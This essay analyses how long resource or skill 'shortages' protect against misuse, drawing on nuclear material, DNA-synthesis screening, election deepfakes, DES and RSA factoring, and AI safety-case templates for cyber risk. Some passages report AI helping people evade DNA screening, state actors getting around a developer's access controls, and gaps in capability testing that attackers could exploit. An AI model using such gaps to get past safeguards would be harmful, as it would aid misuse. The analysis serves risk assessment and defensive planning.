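Recent computer-based tests cover more of laboratory work than older question-and-answer tests, but still leave out the hands-on part. On 6 November OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 tasks in which a model interprets raw laboratory data, including ambiguous images and failed experiments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes another test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out a laboratory project on harmless organisms entirely in simulation, so nothing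 could go wrong for physical reasons.

One test suggests that models still lack some of an experienced scientist's judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the private records of real laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time and asked them what to do next. (An older test called LAB-Bench is unrelated.) GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The criteria are based on what each laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but reasonable choice. Each agent tried each task only once.

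The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but seldom chose the right next one. When the researchers added a one-sentence hint, the agents showed that they already had the knowledge they needed. An experienced biologist working with such an agent could often supply that hint but a novice usually could not, so the same model might help them by very different amounts.

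## Shortages that lasted, and harms that did not follow

In the 2025 laboratory trials, the skill barrier held up better than most forecasters had expected. A list of failed safety arguments leaves out cases like this, so anyone who studies only such a list will overestimate how often shortages end. They may also overestimate the damage, because some shortages have ended without the predicted harm.

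### Nuclear material

After the Second World War, many people believed that the atomic bomb depended on a secret that could reach another country on a few pieces of paper. In 1964 an American weapons laboratory began a project to find out how much protection secrecy gave. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the project tested what a few capable physicists could achieve with access only to unclassified technology. In 1967 it concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a credible nuclear weapon, according to declassified documents reported by the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute at George Washington University.

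A safety argument that relied on secret knowledge would therefore have stopped working by 1967. One that relied on the scarcity of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb, would have held up much longer. The National Security Archive still describes access to this material as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but in 2026 there are nine.

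Anyone can copy the design of a nuclear bomb, but each bomb needs its own fissile material. Producing that material takes large, expensive plants that are difficult to hide. Governments guard their stocks, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries do not divert civilian material to weapons.

The number of nuclear powers is only a rough measure of how well this barrier works, because many governments that could probably have built a bomb signed treaties or relied on an ally instead. North Korea obtained the material and tested a weapon in 2006, so the shortage may only delay a determined state. The shortage is a much stronger barrier to a small group, which has no territory for a plant.

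### Orders for synthetic DNA

Anyone can copy a DNA sequence as text, but many scientists who want the synthetic DNA itself order it from a specialised company. The company can check what the order contains and who placed it before making anything.

In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that screening software had missed some AI-redesigned sequences of concern, and that updates had closed most of the gap. According to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), researchers from six universities warned in 2026 that current AI models could help people evade such software, but did not report anyone doing so.

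The rules are less settled than those for nuclear material. An American framework from 2024 required scientists with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screen their orders. In a May 2025 executive order, the president told officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. A policy change could therefore weaken this barrier even if the technology stayed the same. The barrier could also grow stronger if governments extend the rules or suppliers improve their software.

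### What researchers counted in 2024

Many people expected deepfakes to disrupt the 2024 elections. That January, the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the world's most severe short-term risk and warned that AI was making it worse. The same month, voters in New Hampshire received a recorded call in which a clone of President Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the state's primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1.

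The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan later examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they report that 39 of the cases involved no intent to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Four other cases were financial scams, which leaves 35 attempts to mislead people about politics.

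Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, looked for fakes that had spread widely during the 2024 elections. They confirmed 16 during the British general election and 11 during the European elections that summer (Carter, *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*). They found far more in the American campaign but still called the volume relatively moderate, according to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin (*How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, 2024). In January 2025, Stockwell told a parliamentary committee that the institute had found no conclusive evidence of a meaningful effect on any 2024 result (*Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*).

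These counts include only fakes that somebody noticed, and the most convincing ones are the most likely to be missed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may have many gaps, though they note that another tracker listed only 133 cases over a longer period. It is also very hard to measure how one message affects a vote. There is good evidence that prominent deepfakes were much rarer than people had feared, but weaker evidence that none of them changed a result.

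### Cheap edits, reach and trust

Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that in each deceptive case, a similar fake made without AI, for example with a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. In India, somebody cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict victory for the prime minister. An American project that tracked false claims about the 2024 election found cheap fakes made without AI seven times as often as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes.

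If these estimates are right, making a deceptive clip was never the bottleneck, so making clips cheaper leads to few additional successful deceptions. However, the estimates apply to single items. At a few hundred dollars per video, 10,000 personalised videos would cost a few million dollars, and the 2024 cases give little evidence about campaigns on that scale.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the main bottleneck is distribution, because AI makes false content cheaper to produce but not to spread. Viewers have limited time, so extra fakes compete for the same attention, which limits propaganda much as a fixed stock of material limits the number of weapons. They also argue that false stories succeed mainly with people who already agree with them and don't need a sophisticated fake. Stockwell similarly concluded that people who watched political deepfakes in 2024 often already shared the views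 expressed in them. Kapoor and Narayanan think their account may fit best where politics is polarised, races are close and the leading parties can reach voters equally well. It might therefore be less reliable in a local contest where voters know little about the candidates.

Fear of punishment may also have discouraged some forgers. The political consultant behind the Biden call faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and PolitiFact notes that nobody repeated the call. One case is weak evidence of deterrence, though, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted the consultant in 2025.

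An essay in The New Atlantis reached the right conclusion for a reason that did not last. Written after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it argued that deepfakes were not worth the trouble because propagandists would have to buy expensive processors, hire engineers and spend weeks training models. Two years later, the magician needed none of these. But the essay also observed that older tricks worked better. Debunkers took a week to disprove a bombing that Russia had apparently staged before the invasion, but only minutes to expose a fake video of President Zelensky. This second reason could still hold after the price of deepfakes fell, because it does not depend on price.

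### The elections of 2025 and 2026

Later campaigns are a harder test of the sceptics' account, because AI-generated content had become common. American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts for the 2026 midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90% of the adverts. In October, Rogelberg reported that more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose the use of AI (2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

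According to Javaid (2026) in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, the AI-generated adverts did not sway voters. Republicans suffered heavy losses, and James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates, won a Senate seat in Texas. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because Republicans might have lost by more without the adverts, and an advert made with AI is not necessarily a deepfake. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

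The spending bears on an old question about whether propagandists avoided deepfakes in the 2020 election because they were hard to make or because easier methods were available. Deepfake use grew so much once the tools improved that difficulty was probably part of the reason. But the $187 million was the cost of promotion. Although AI had made adverts cheap to produce, campaigns still had to pay for an audience, as one would expect from Kapoor and Narayanan's argument.

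In Hungary, the governing party, Fidesz, used AI-generated content on a scale that no other EU country had experienced, and lost the 2026 election. *Hungary's 2026 Election*, by Krekó, Demény and colleagues, describes a survey of 1,000 people that March, in which 73% had come across such content on social media. Of those who had seen deepfake videos, 52% had been unsure whether a video was real. The survey also found that 37% had at some point believed manipulated content was real, a figure that must leave out anyone who never discovered the mistake.

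The survey did not show how the people who had been fooled voted, but a campaign can evidently mislead many people and still lose. Krekó and colleagues think this one lost partly because Hungarians disliked the method, which 90% called entirely unacceptable in politics. They also credit early warnings about manipulation, independent news outlets, and an opposition leader whom voters trusted more than the prime minister. These explanations are plausible, but they were offered after the fact, and one election isn't enough to tell which of them mattered.

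Timing and a trusted messenger could still make a fake much more damaging. Days before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. Connolly won, but in a closer race a fake released on the last evening might sway voters before anyone could correct it. The Scottish Election Study's *Fake news, real concern* (2026) describes a case from November 2025 in which Fox News acknowledged that it had reported a story as fact based on an AI-generated video. A broadcaster that makes this mistake gives the forger an audience and credibility. Krekó and colleagues mention that fake audio recordings might have moved some voters towards the winning party in Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election.

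British evidence from 2026 is mixed. Before the May elections, 30% of voters saw AI-generated or deepfake material about a candidate or politician, according to a poll reported in Lepper's *Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates* (2026). But the biggest investigation during the campaign by Full Fact, the country's main fact-checking charity, was into misleading bar charts in leaflets, according to its *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* (2026).

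Distribution may also be getting easier. PoliticsHome's *MPs racing to tackle AI deepfakes ahead of next elections* describes a set of channels with more than 56,000 videos and almost 1.2 billion views in 2025, an average of about 21,000 views per video. The experts and politicians interviewed for the article worried more about a flood of synthetic content than about one viral fake. The view counts don't show whether the videos changed any votes, but they are a reason to doubt that reach will always be scarce.

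Some harms occur even when no one changes their vote. Full Fact found people doubting a genuine photograph of the Scottish politician John Swinney because his party had edited it to lighten a billboard. Stockwell recounts that a British candidate was abused online in 2024 after people wrongly decided that the candidate was not real. Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, also found people using AI in election periods to run financial scams and discourage voting. Britain's Electoral Commission responded by testing detection software from April to June 2026. Human analysts review whatever the software flags, and the commission can then ask platforms to remove it.

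### What separates the cases

Nuclear weapons and political deepfakes differ in almost every relevant respect. Sexual deepfakes and voice fraud, where harm did follow, help show which of these differences are important.

| Case | Can people copy the scarce resource? | Does anyone guard it? | Does another step limit the harm? | Do many people want the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No | Yes, closely | Yes | No |
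| Misuse of synthetic DNA | Only the sequence | Partly | Yes, laboratory skill | No |
| Political deepfakes | Yes | Very little | Yes, reach and trust | Yes, but cheap edits also work |
| Sexual deepfakes | Yes | Very little before 2026 | Hardly | Yes |
| Voice-cloning fraud | Yes | Partly | Yes, the victim must believe it and pay | Yes |

How long a shortage lasts depends most on whether people can copy the resource, while whether harm follows depends more on the remaining steps and on how many people want the result.

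Easier forgery did far more damage in private life than in politics. An election involves millions of voters, so a political forger is limited by how many people see the forgery and believe it. A boy who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate needs only a few dozen viewers, and the image can humiliate her even if they all know it is fake. A fraudster has to convince only one person for a few minutes.

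Low demand is a less dependable protection than a missing resource. Very few people want to cause an epidemic, so attempts are rare, but a single success could kill many people. Demand can also change quickly. Campaigns had almost no interest in AI adverts in 2024 but spent heavily on them two years later.

### How much a quiet record proves

Kapoor and Narayanan's general argument is that a new capability does little harm until somebody overcomes the barriers to using it. They note that people predicted waves of disinformation when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, when Meta released its LLaMA model in 2023, and when AI image editing reached smartphones in 2024. They found no evidence of large-scale voter persuasion with such models. Repeated false alarms are a fair reason to doubt the next prediction, at least if it concerns the same harm.

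Years without harm are much weaker evidence when the harm is rare and very large. In Righetti's model of bioterrorism, help from future AI systems raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1.0%. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 98.5% at the lower rate and still 90.4% at the higher rate. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would, after ten years without an epidemic, give the lower rate a probability of only 52%.

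Evidence from elections accumulates much faster, since 2025 alone had more than 100 national elections, according to Stockwell. If deepfakes decided one election in ten, the chance of seeing no case in 100 independent elections would be about 0.003%. Finding no cases in that many elections would rule out frequent, decisive effects, but only if researchers could recognise when a deepfake had decided an election, which they often couldn't in a close race.

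For rare harms, failed or interrupted attempts can give earlier warning than completed ones. Bettelheim and Owens report that Anthropic disclosed five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, all of which it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company did not take these cases as a sign that an attack was imminent, and said that harmful intent is difficult to distinguish from legitimate research. It also reported that state actors of concern routinely got around its access controls. A count of completed attacks would have been zero over those months whether or not such efforts were increasing.

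## How fast requirements fall

How long a shrinking shortage protects people depends on how wide the margin is and how fast the requirement falls. Suppose the requirement falls by half every h months. After t months it is

R(t) = R(0) × 2^(−t/h)

where R(0) is the requirement today and h is the halving time. If the offender's means stay at A, the margin today is M = R(0)/A. It runs out when R(t) has dropped to A, which happens after

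t = h × log2(M)

The logarithm is the number of times the requirement must halve to use up the margin. A 16-fold margin takes four halvings, so it lasts 32 months if h is 8 months and about 14 months if h is 3.6 months.

Doubling the margin makes it last only one halving time longer. An analyst who mistakes a 16-fold margin for a 32-fold one will expect it to last five halving times instead of four. An analyst who believes that the halving time h is 8 months when it is really 4 will expect the margin to last twice as long as it does. Estimating h well therefore matters more than measuring the margin exactly.

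Offenders' resources usually grow too. If the requirement halves every h months and their resources double every g months, the margin between the two halves every 1/(1/h + 1/g) months. With h at 8 and g at 24, the margin halves every 6 months, so a 16-fold margin lasts 24 months instead of the 32 it would last if offenders' resources stayed constant.

### Halving times from published figures

The estimate of h from two observations is the time between them divided by the number of halvings. Adobe's VoCo needed 20 minutes of speech in November 2016, and Microsoft's VALL-E needed three seconds in January 2023. The drop from 1,200 seconds to 3 is 400-fold, or 8.6 halvings, in 74 months, so each halving took roughly nine months. In Puri's data, the model size needed for a fixed benchmark score fell about tenfold in a year. That is 3.3 halvings, or one every 3.6 months.

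Other public data series show different rates of decline. Puri notes that GPT-4's output cost $120 per million tokens in early 2023, and that GPT-4.1, which does about as well on many tests, costs roughly a fifteenth of that. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, about 25 months after GPT-4. The table also includes the long-run price of computation on AI chips and Karpathy's comparison of GPT-2 training costs.

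| Requirement | Fall | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size for a fixed benchmark score | 10-fold | 12 months | 3.6 months |
| Price of output from a GPT-4-level model | 15-fold | 25 months | 6.4 months |
| Speech needed to clone a voice | 400-fold | 74 months | 8.6 months |
| Cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 | 590-fold | 84 months | 9.1 months |
| Price of computation on AI chips | 2-fold | 24 months | 24 months |

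A 16-fold margin would last 14 months at the fastest of these rates and eight years at the slowest. The slowest rate applies to someone who keeps using the same method on cheaper chips. The other rates also include improvements in methods, so they are more relevant once offenders can get the better methods.

### Why these figures are rough

None of the series for AI models or voices holds quality constant. Voice clones became much more convincing between 2016 and 2023, so the speech needed for a clone of any given quality probably fell more than 400-fold. The model-size series may instead overstate the fall, because developers may have tuned small models to the benchmarks, although Puri found similar trends on each of the six tests separately. For each date, Puri used the 25th-percentile size among qualifying models, which describes a typical small model, but an offender needs only the best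 one available.

A trend drawn from two end points also doesn't show when the fall happened. Almost all of the fall in sample length had happened by 2018, and if the series ends there, the halving time is between 1.6 and 2.9 months. The length could hardly fall further, because a clip has to contain some speech. Extending the nine-month trend to December 2026 would predict voice cloning from less than a tenth of a second of audio.

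Requirements often fall in jumps. The cost of matching GPT-2 took nine months to halve on average, but it halved twice in three and a half months at the end of 2025. Suppose a requirement stays flat and then drops 16-fold every 32 months. Its average halving time is 8 months, so the formula gives a 16-fold margin 32 months. But an analyst who does not know when the last drop happened should expect to wait only 16 months, and there is a one-in-four chance that the whole margin disappears within 8. (These numbers are invented.)

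Finally, laboratory results usually come before public tools. Neither VoCo nor VALL-E was on sale when its developers demonstrated it. A constant delay between the two stages would postpone every date by the same amount without changing h. If the delay is shrinking, as it may be for open-weight models that can hack, the requirement for ordinary offenders falls faster than in the laboratory series.

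### What it cost to break DES

Cryptographers have put prices and dates on bottleneck arguments since the 1970s, so theirs is the longest record to check. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the American government adopted in 1977, had a 56-bit key. An attacker might have to try all 72 quadrillion or so possible keys, so the dispute was over how much a machine that could do this would cost.

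In 1976 the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, held a workshop on advances in computing and asked participants to design a machine that could break DES by trying every key. The record of a later Bureau meeting gives the workshop's estimates: the machine would cost at least $72 million, would not be ready until 1990, would take about 20 hours to try every key, and would probably not work. One participant put the cost at around $200 million. According to O'Reilly's *7.5 Breaking DES*, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two academic critics of the cipher, estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a key in roughly a day.

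People at the meeting also heard claims that the cost would fall tenfold every five years, or halve every 18 months. At that rate, the $72 million machine would cost under $1 million by about 1986. The general response was that the key was still good enough for money transfers and other economic data.

By 1993 there was a detailed published design for a machine that would cost an estimated $1 million and find a key in three and a half hours on average. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, announced that it had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days. The drop from $20 million to $250,000 is an 80-fold fall in 21 years, or one halving every 40 months. This overstates how fast the price fell for a given speed, because the 1998 machine was slower than the one Diffie and Hellman had described.

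The critics were right that the key was too short, but costs then fell less than half as fast as claimed in the 1970s. If the cost had fallen tenfold every five years, the 1998 machine would have cost about $1,300. The officials' starting price was the larger problem. In the 1990s, the two sides disagreed even about prices that anyone could have checked. The US National Security Agency (NSA) put one type of component at about $1,000, while a group of outside cryptographers had a manufacturer's quote of $10. If costs halve every 40 months, a hundredfold difference in price changes the estimate of when the shortage ends by 22 years.

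In the foreword to a book about the machine, Diffie (1998) expected people to keep using DES despite the machine's success, because too much equipment relied on the cipher. He thought they would do so by "convincing themselves that it is adequate for their needs".

### The 129-digit challenge

The security of RSA rests on the difficulty of factoring a large number into the two primes that produced it. When its inventors described it in 1977, they set a public challenge with a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129. One of them, Ronald Rivest, estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers with computers connected over the internet factored RSA-129 in 1994, after eight months of work.

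Cheaper computing explains very little of the difference. Even at the claimed rate of tenfold every five years, computation would have become only about 2,000 times cheaper in that time, and adding hundreds of volunteers still leaves a gap of many orders of magnitude. Much of that gap closed because mathematicians found better ways to factor, which nobody could have predicted from chip prices.

The 1994 team concluded that 512-bit keys, which were then common, were vulnerable to any organisation willing to spend a few million dollars and wait a few months. Another public team factored a 512-bit number in 1999.

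### Key lengths with end dates

NIST's key-length guidance uses this experience to set dates for retiring keys. Each bit of strength doubles the work needed to break a key, so a key that is n bits beyond an attacker's reach comes within reach after that work has halved n times. If each halving takes time h, the margin lasts h × n.

NIST stopped allowing 1,024-bit RSA keys for new digital signatures at the end of 2013. Nobody has publicly factored a key of that length, but in November 2026 Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents working with cryptographers had found two ways to reduce the resources needed to attack such keys. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Anyone who followed the guidance had stopped relying on the shorter keys almost 13 years earlier. The people at risk are those whose old systems still use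 them, much as Diffie had expected with DES.

### Two records in 16 days

According to Scientific American, the company founded by RSA's inventors published a list of numbers in 1991 and offered cash prizes for factoring them. The prizes have ended, but people still use the list to track publicly known factoring ability.

| Date | Record (bits) |
|---|---|
| December 2009 | 768 |
| December 2019 | 795 |
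| February 2020 | 829 |
| 3 September 2026 | 862 |
| 19 September 2026 | 896 |

The 2009 factoring record stood for ten years (Schneier 2019, *RSA-240 Factored*). Factoring the 829-bit number took about 2,700 core-years, equivalent to one processor core running for 2,700 years (Schneier 2020, *RSA-250 Factored*). That record lasted until Eric Lu of Cognition factored the 862-bit number (Gudipati 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic set the 896-bit record with Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis 2026) gives the date and the factors. Lu and Weis both had help from AI coding agents, and *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic 2026) reports that the second record used idle processors.

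Only the second of the two records was ahead of the trend, though together they look like a sudden break from it. Between 2009 and 2020 the record rose by about six bits a year. At that pace it would reach 868 bits in September 2026, slightly above Lu's result, and 896 bits only in 2031. By the standard estimate, the 896-bit number takes around seven times as much work as the 829-bit one. Cheaper chips alone would have provided roughly that increase in computing power in six and a half years.

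This suggests that the computing power for a new record was already available, but no specialist had had the time to use it. AI agents made that labour much cheaper. Records show only what people have attempted, so the lack of new records after 2020 was poor evidence that the requirement had stopped falling. According to Ivezic, Weis said that many organisations with large fleets of data-centre processors could now attack 1,024-bit keys.

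### How long 2,048-bit keys might last

Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that an 862-bit key has a strength of 74 bits. NIST rates a 2,048-bit key at 112 bits, a gap of 38 halvings. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous website that monitors factoring records, extrapolates from the 896-bit record and estimates that a 2,048-bit key is about 35 billion times harder to factor, a gap of 35 halvings. Thirty-five halvings would take 70 years at the 24-month rate for chips, or ten and a half years at 3.6 months, the fastest rate in the earlier table. Nothing in the factoring record suggests such a fast rate, and the website attributes the 2026 records to faster engineering, not new mathematics.

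The long estimate still does not justify using these keys until the 2090s. A government may have a thousand times the budget of someone using idle machines, so it could wait for ten fewer halvings. A new method could remove many more, as one did for RSA-129. A large quantum computer would make such a method possible. In 2019 researchers estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and by 2025 an estimate was below one million. The estimated requirement halved about every 17 months, although quantum computers remain far from meeting it. The largest number listed on the monitoring website as factored by a quantum computer using the relevant method is 21.

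NIST's timetable for replacing RSA discourages 2,048-bit keys after 2030 and prohibits them after 2035. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), an executive order of June 2026 set similar deadlines for American agencies, whose most important systems are due to change by 2030 or 2031.

On 2 December 2026, American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant methods. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, argues that after this episode the real measure of an organisation's readiness is whether it can change its cipher instead of trusting any single one.

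The replacements have uncertain margins too. Days earlier, Anthropic had published theoretical work on lattice-based cryptography, which underlies some of the new quantum-resistant standards. Matishak and Martin report that Anthropic saw no practical consequences for today's systems but had less long-term confidence in one class of these methods. NIST (2026) said the next day that it remained confident in its standards, but that it and other cryptographers urgently needed to re-evaluate their projections. Even the best-documented end dates are forecasts, and new results can call them into question within a week.

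### When models would match virologists

Cryptographers can extrapolate from a measured amount of work, but for most AI abilities, analysts rely on people's forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Respondents estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how that risk would change if models gained certain abilities.

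According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained one of several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. The typical respondent did not expect a model to match the virologists before 2030. Testing with SecureBio indicated that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, so the forecast was already about five years too late when the survey came out.

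The later survey by Parry and colleagues took place after models had reached this level, but its median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%, for a slightly broader range of disasters. The earlier answers, taken literally, implied an immediate fivefold increase. The two surveys had different respondents, and some in the later one may not have known about the result. The test may also have seemed more alarming as a hypothetical than it did once a model had passed it and epidemics were no more common.

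### Whether the errors run one way

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests it would have been wise to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18.

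Some of the forecasting errors were large. In August 2025 Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 94% by September 2026, in about a quarter of the time Todd had allowed. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

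Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. Todd had also underestimated how steady proportional growth adds up. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in one period, the same progress takes it from 10% to 20%, but people tend to expect 12%. An analyst who sees a requirement halve from 1,000 hours to 500 can make the equivalent mistake by expecting each later period to reduce the difficulty by only a small, familiar amount.

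Other scorecards show errors in the opposite direction. AI 2027, published in 2025, described a scenario of very rapid progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their scenario's measurable predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had gone at roughly 65% of the pace described, which they later revised to about 75%. At 75%, a change expected in 12 months takes 16. This error is much smaller than the ones on mathematics, and Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

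AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent predictions and had settled five by August 2026. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The other four, including the claim that radiologists would soon be obsolete, expected too much too soon. The site picks the most publicized predictions, so these failures are better evidence about public boasts than about careful forecasts.

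Much of the disagreement arises because the forecasts cover different subjects. Since 2025, careful forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast test scores and company revenue would rise. They have been about right, or have overestimated the speed of change, when forecasting the physical world or the wider economy. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, while forecasters expected novices in the laboratory trial to achieve far more than they did. Forecasts of what a model can answer may therefore need correcting in the opposite direction from forecasts of what a person can then do.

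The forecasts also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Most of the recent misses on test scores come from the same 18 months and the same unexpected acceleration, so dozens of them amount to little more than one observation about how forecasters handle a change of pace. If progress slowed sharply in 2027, the same forecasters could overestimate it just as uniformly. Todd reports making more accurate forecasts after correcting both mistakes at the end of 2025, but that correction has been tested for less than a year.

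## How evaluations, safety cases and rules should treat a shortage

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress, so a developer cannot rely on a forecast of how long a shortage will last. But it can list the shortages its safety argument relies on and decide in advance when to stop relying on them. Companies have often left this reliance implicit. OpenAI acknowledged in its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), that "our models' own limitations" had until then given it confidence that its systems were safe to release.

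### Inability arguments

OpenAI's reasoning was an inability argument, meaning an argument that a system is not capable enough to cause a harm even without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues list three alternatives for more capable systems. A developer can argue that safeguards will prevent harm (control), that the system will behave well although it could do harm (trustworthiness), or that AI advisers who have proved credible judge it to be safe (deference). According to AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is making an inability argument, even if they don't write it down.

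When the danger is misuse, an inability argument is a claim about people as well as the model, because whether a model is too weak to matter depends on what its users can already do and what else they can obtain.

### A template for hacking

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out such an argument about cyberattacks. It starts with the claim that releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divides this into narrower claims until each is specific enough to test. It also lists "defeaters", reasons a claim might fail.

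The developer first describes how an attack could happen. Goemans and colleagues separate familiar kinds of attack from new ones that AI might make possible. Nobody can list the new ones in advance, so the developer promises to watch for them, revise the safety case if they appear, and take the system offline in an emergency. For familiar attacks, the developer writes risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, a "technical non-expert" uses the system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The system counts as dangerous if it lets this person perform as well as someone in the next tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice". Goemans and colleagues reason that a system that cannot help with the easiest attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones, so the developer needs to test only the risk models for the easiest attacks.

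The second step replaces the attack with proxy tasks, which are safe to run and easy to score. The template uses two sets of capture-the-flag puzzles, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. To interpret the scores, the developer needs to find out how people in each tier perform without the system, either by testing them or by asking experts.

The developer then chooses the test settings, in which the model can work alone, work under a person's supervision, or assist people in an uplift study. Tests of the model alone are necessary even if most users only chat with it, because an attacker with some programming skill could build an agent around it and get better results than by chatting.

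Finally, the developer reports the results. If the system scores below the apprentice's level in every setting, and the testers made a proper effort to bring out its abilities, the developer can argue that the system cannot do the proxy tasks well enough, so it cannot turn a non-expert into an apprentice. The easiest attacks therefore remain out of reach, and harder ones probably do too. Goemans and colleagues offer the template as a proof of concept. They deliberately set no numerical limit on risk, because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test scores to such a number.

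### Where shortages enter the template

At least five shortages support that conclusion, and only some of them appear in it as stated assumptions.

| Part of the case | Assumed shortage | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | The attacker lacks skill | Skilled attackers use the system to save time |
| Pass mark | The attacker's other help is no better than internet search | Another developer releases a capable model |
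| Test setting | The attacker can afford no more time or processing than the testers | Prices fall, or the attacker is patient |
| Effort by testers | The attacker lacks good supporting software | Somebody publishes it |
| Further training | The attacker has no better data than the testers | A state uses its private records of software flaws |

The first row has already caused trouble. In November 2026, Britain's NCSC described attackers who used AI to attack faster without moving up a tier. A developer who followed the template exactly could report no uplift even as attacks multiplied. Goemans and colleagues saw this gap and called for research on how to account for larger and more frequent attacks.

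The fourth row contains a weak bottleneck argument within the larger one. Goemans and colleagues allow testers to put in less effort when the attacker in the risk model is unsophisticated, because such a person would not build elaborate tools. But a novice can use tools that better programmers have shared. Testers should therefore use the best software the attacker could download, even if the attacker could not have written it.

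Evaluators make a less visible assumption when they give a test a fixed processing budget, which is that attackers will stop at the same point. AISI's hardest simulation showed that an attacker could cheaply go past such a limit.

### How much confidence such a case can bear

Every part of the template has to hold for the conclusion to follow, so small doubts about each part compound. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked this out for a fragment of the cyber template with seven components. If the components are independent and each is true with probability c, all seven are true with probability c⁷. Confidence in the fragment reaches 95% only if c is about 99.3%. Even 95% confidence in each component gives only about 70% confidence in the fragment.

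Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can justify 99.3% for claims that involve the future, and a full safety case has many more than seven components. They note that the result depends on the argument's structure. Two independent arguments for the same claim, each 80% likely to be sound, would together give 96%. The gain is smaller if both arguments rest on the same shortage. For example, if an uplift study and an automated test both assume that novices lack good supporting software, one popular download undermines both.

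Barrett and colleagues also found it hard to obtain the probabilities. They suggest having language models stand in for a panel of experts, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce, though not necessarily more accurate. They still think the exercise is worthwhile because looking for numbers exposes weak points in the argument.

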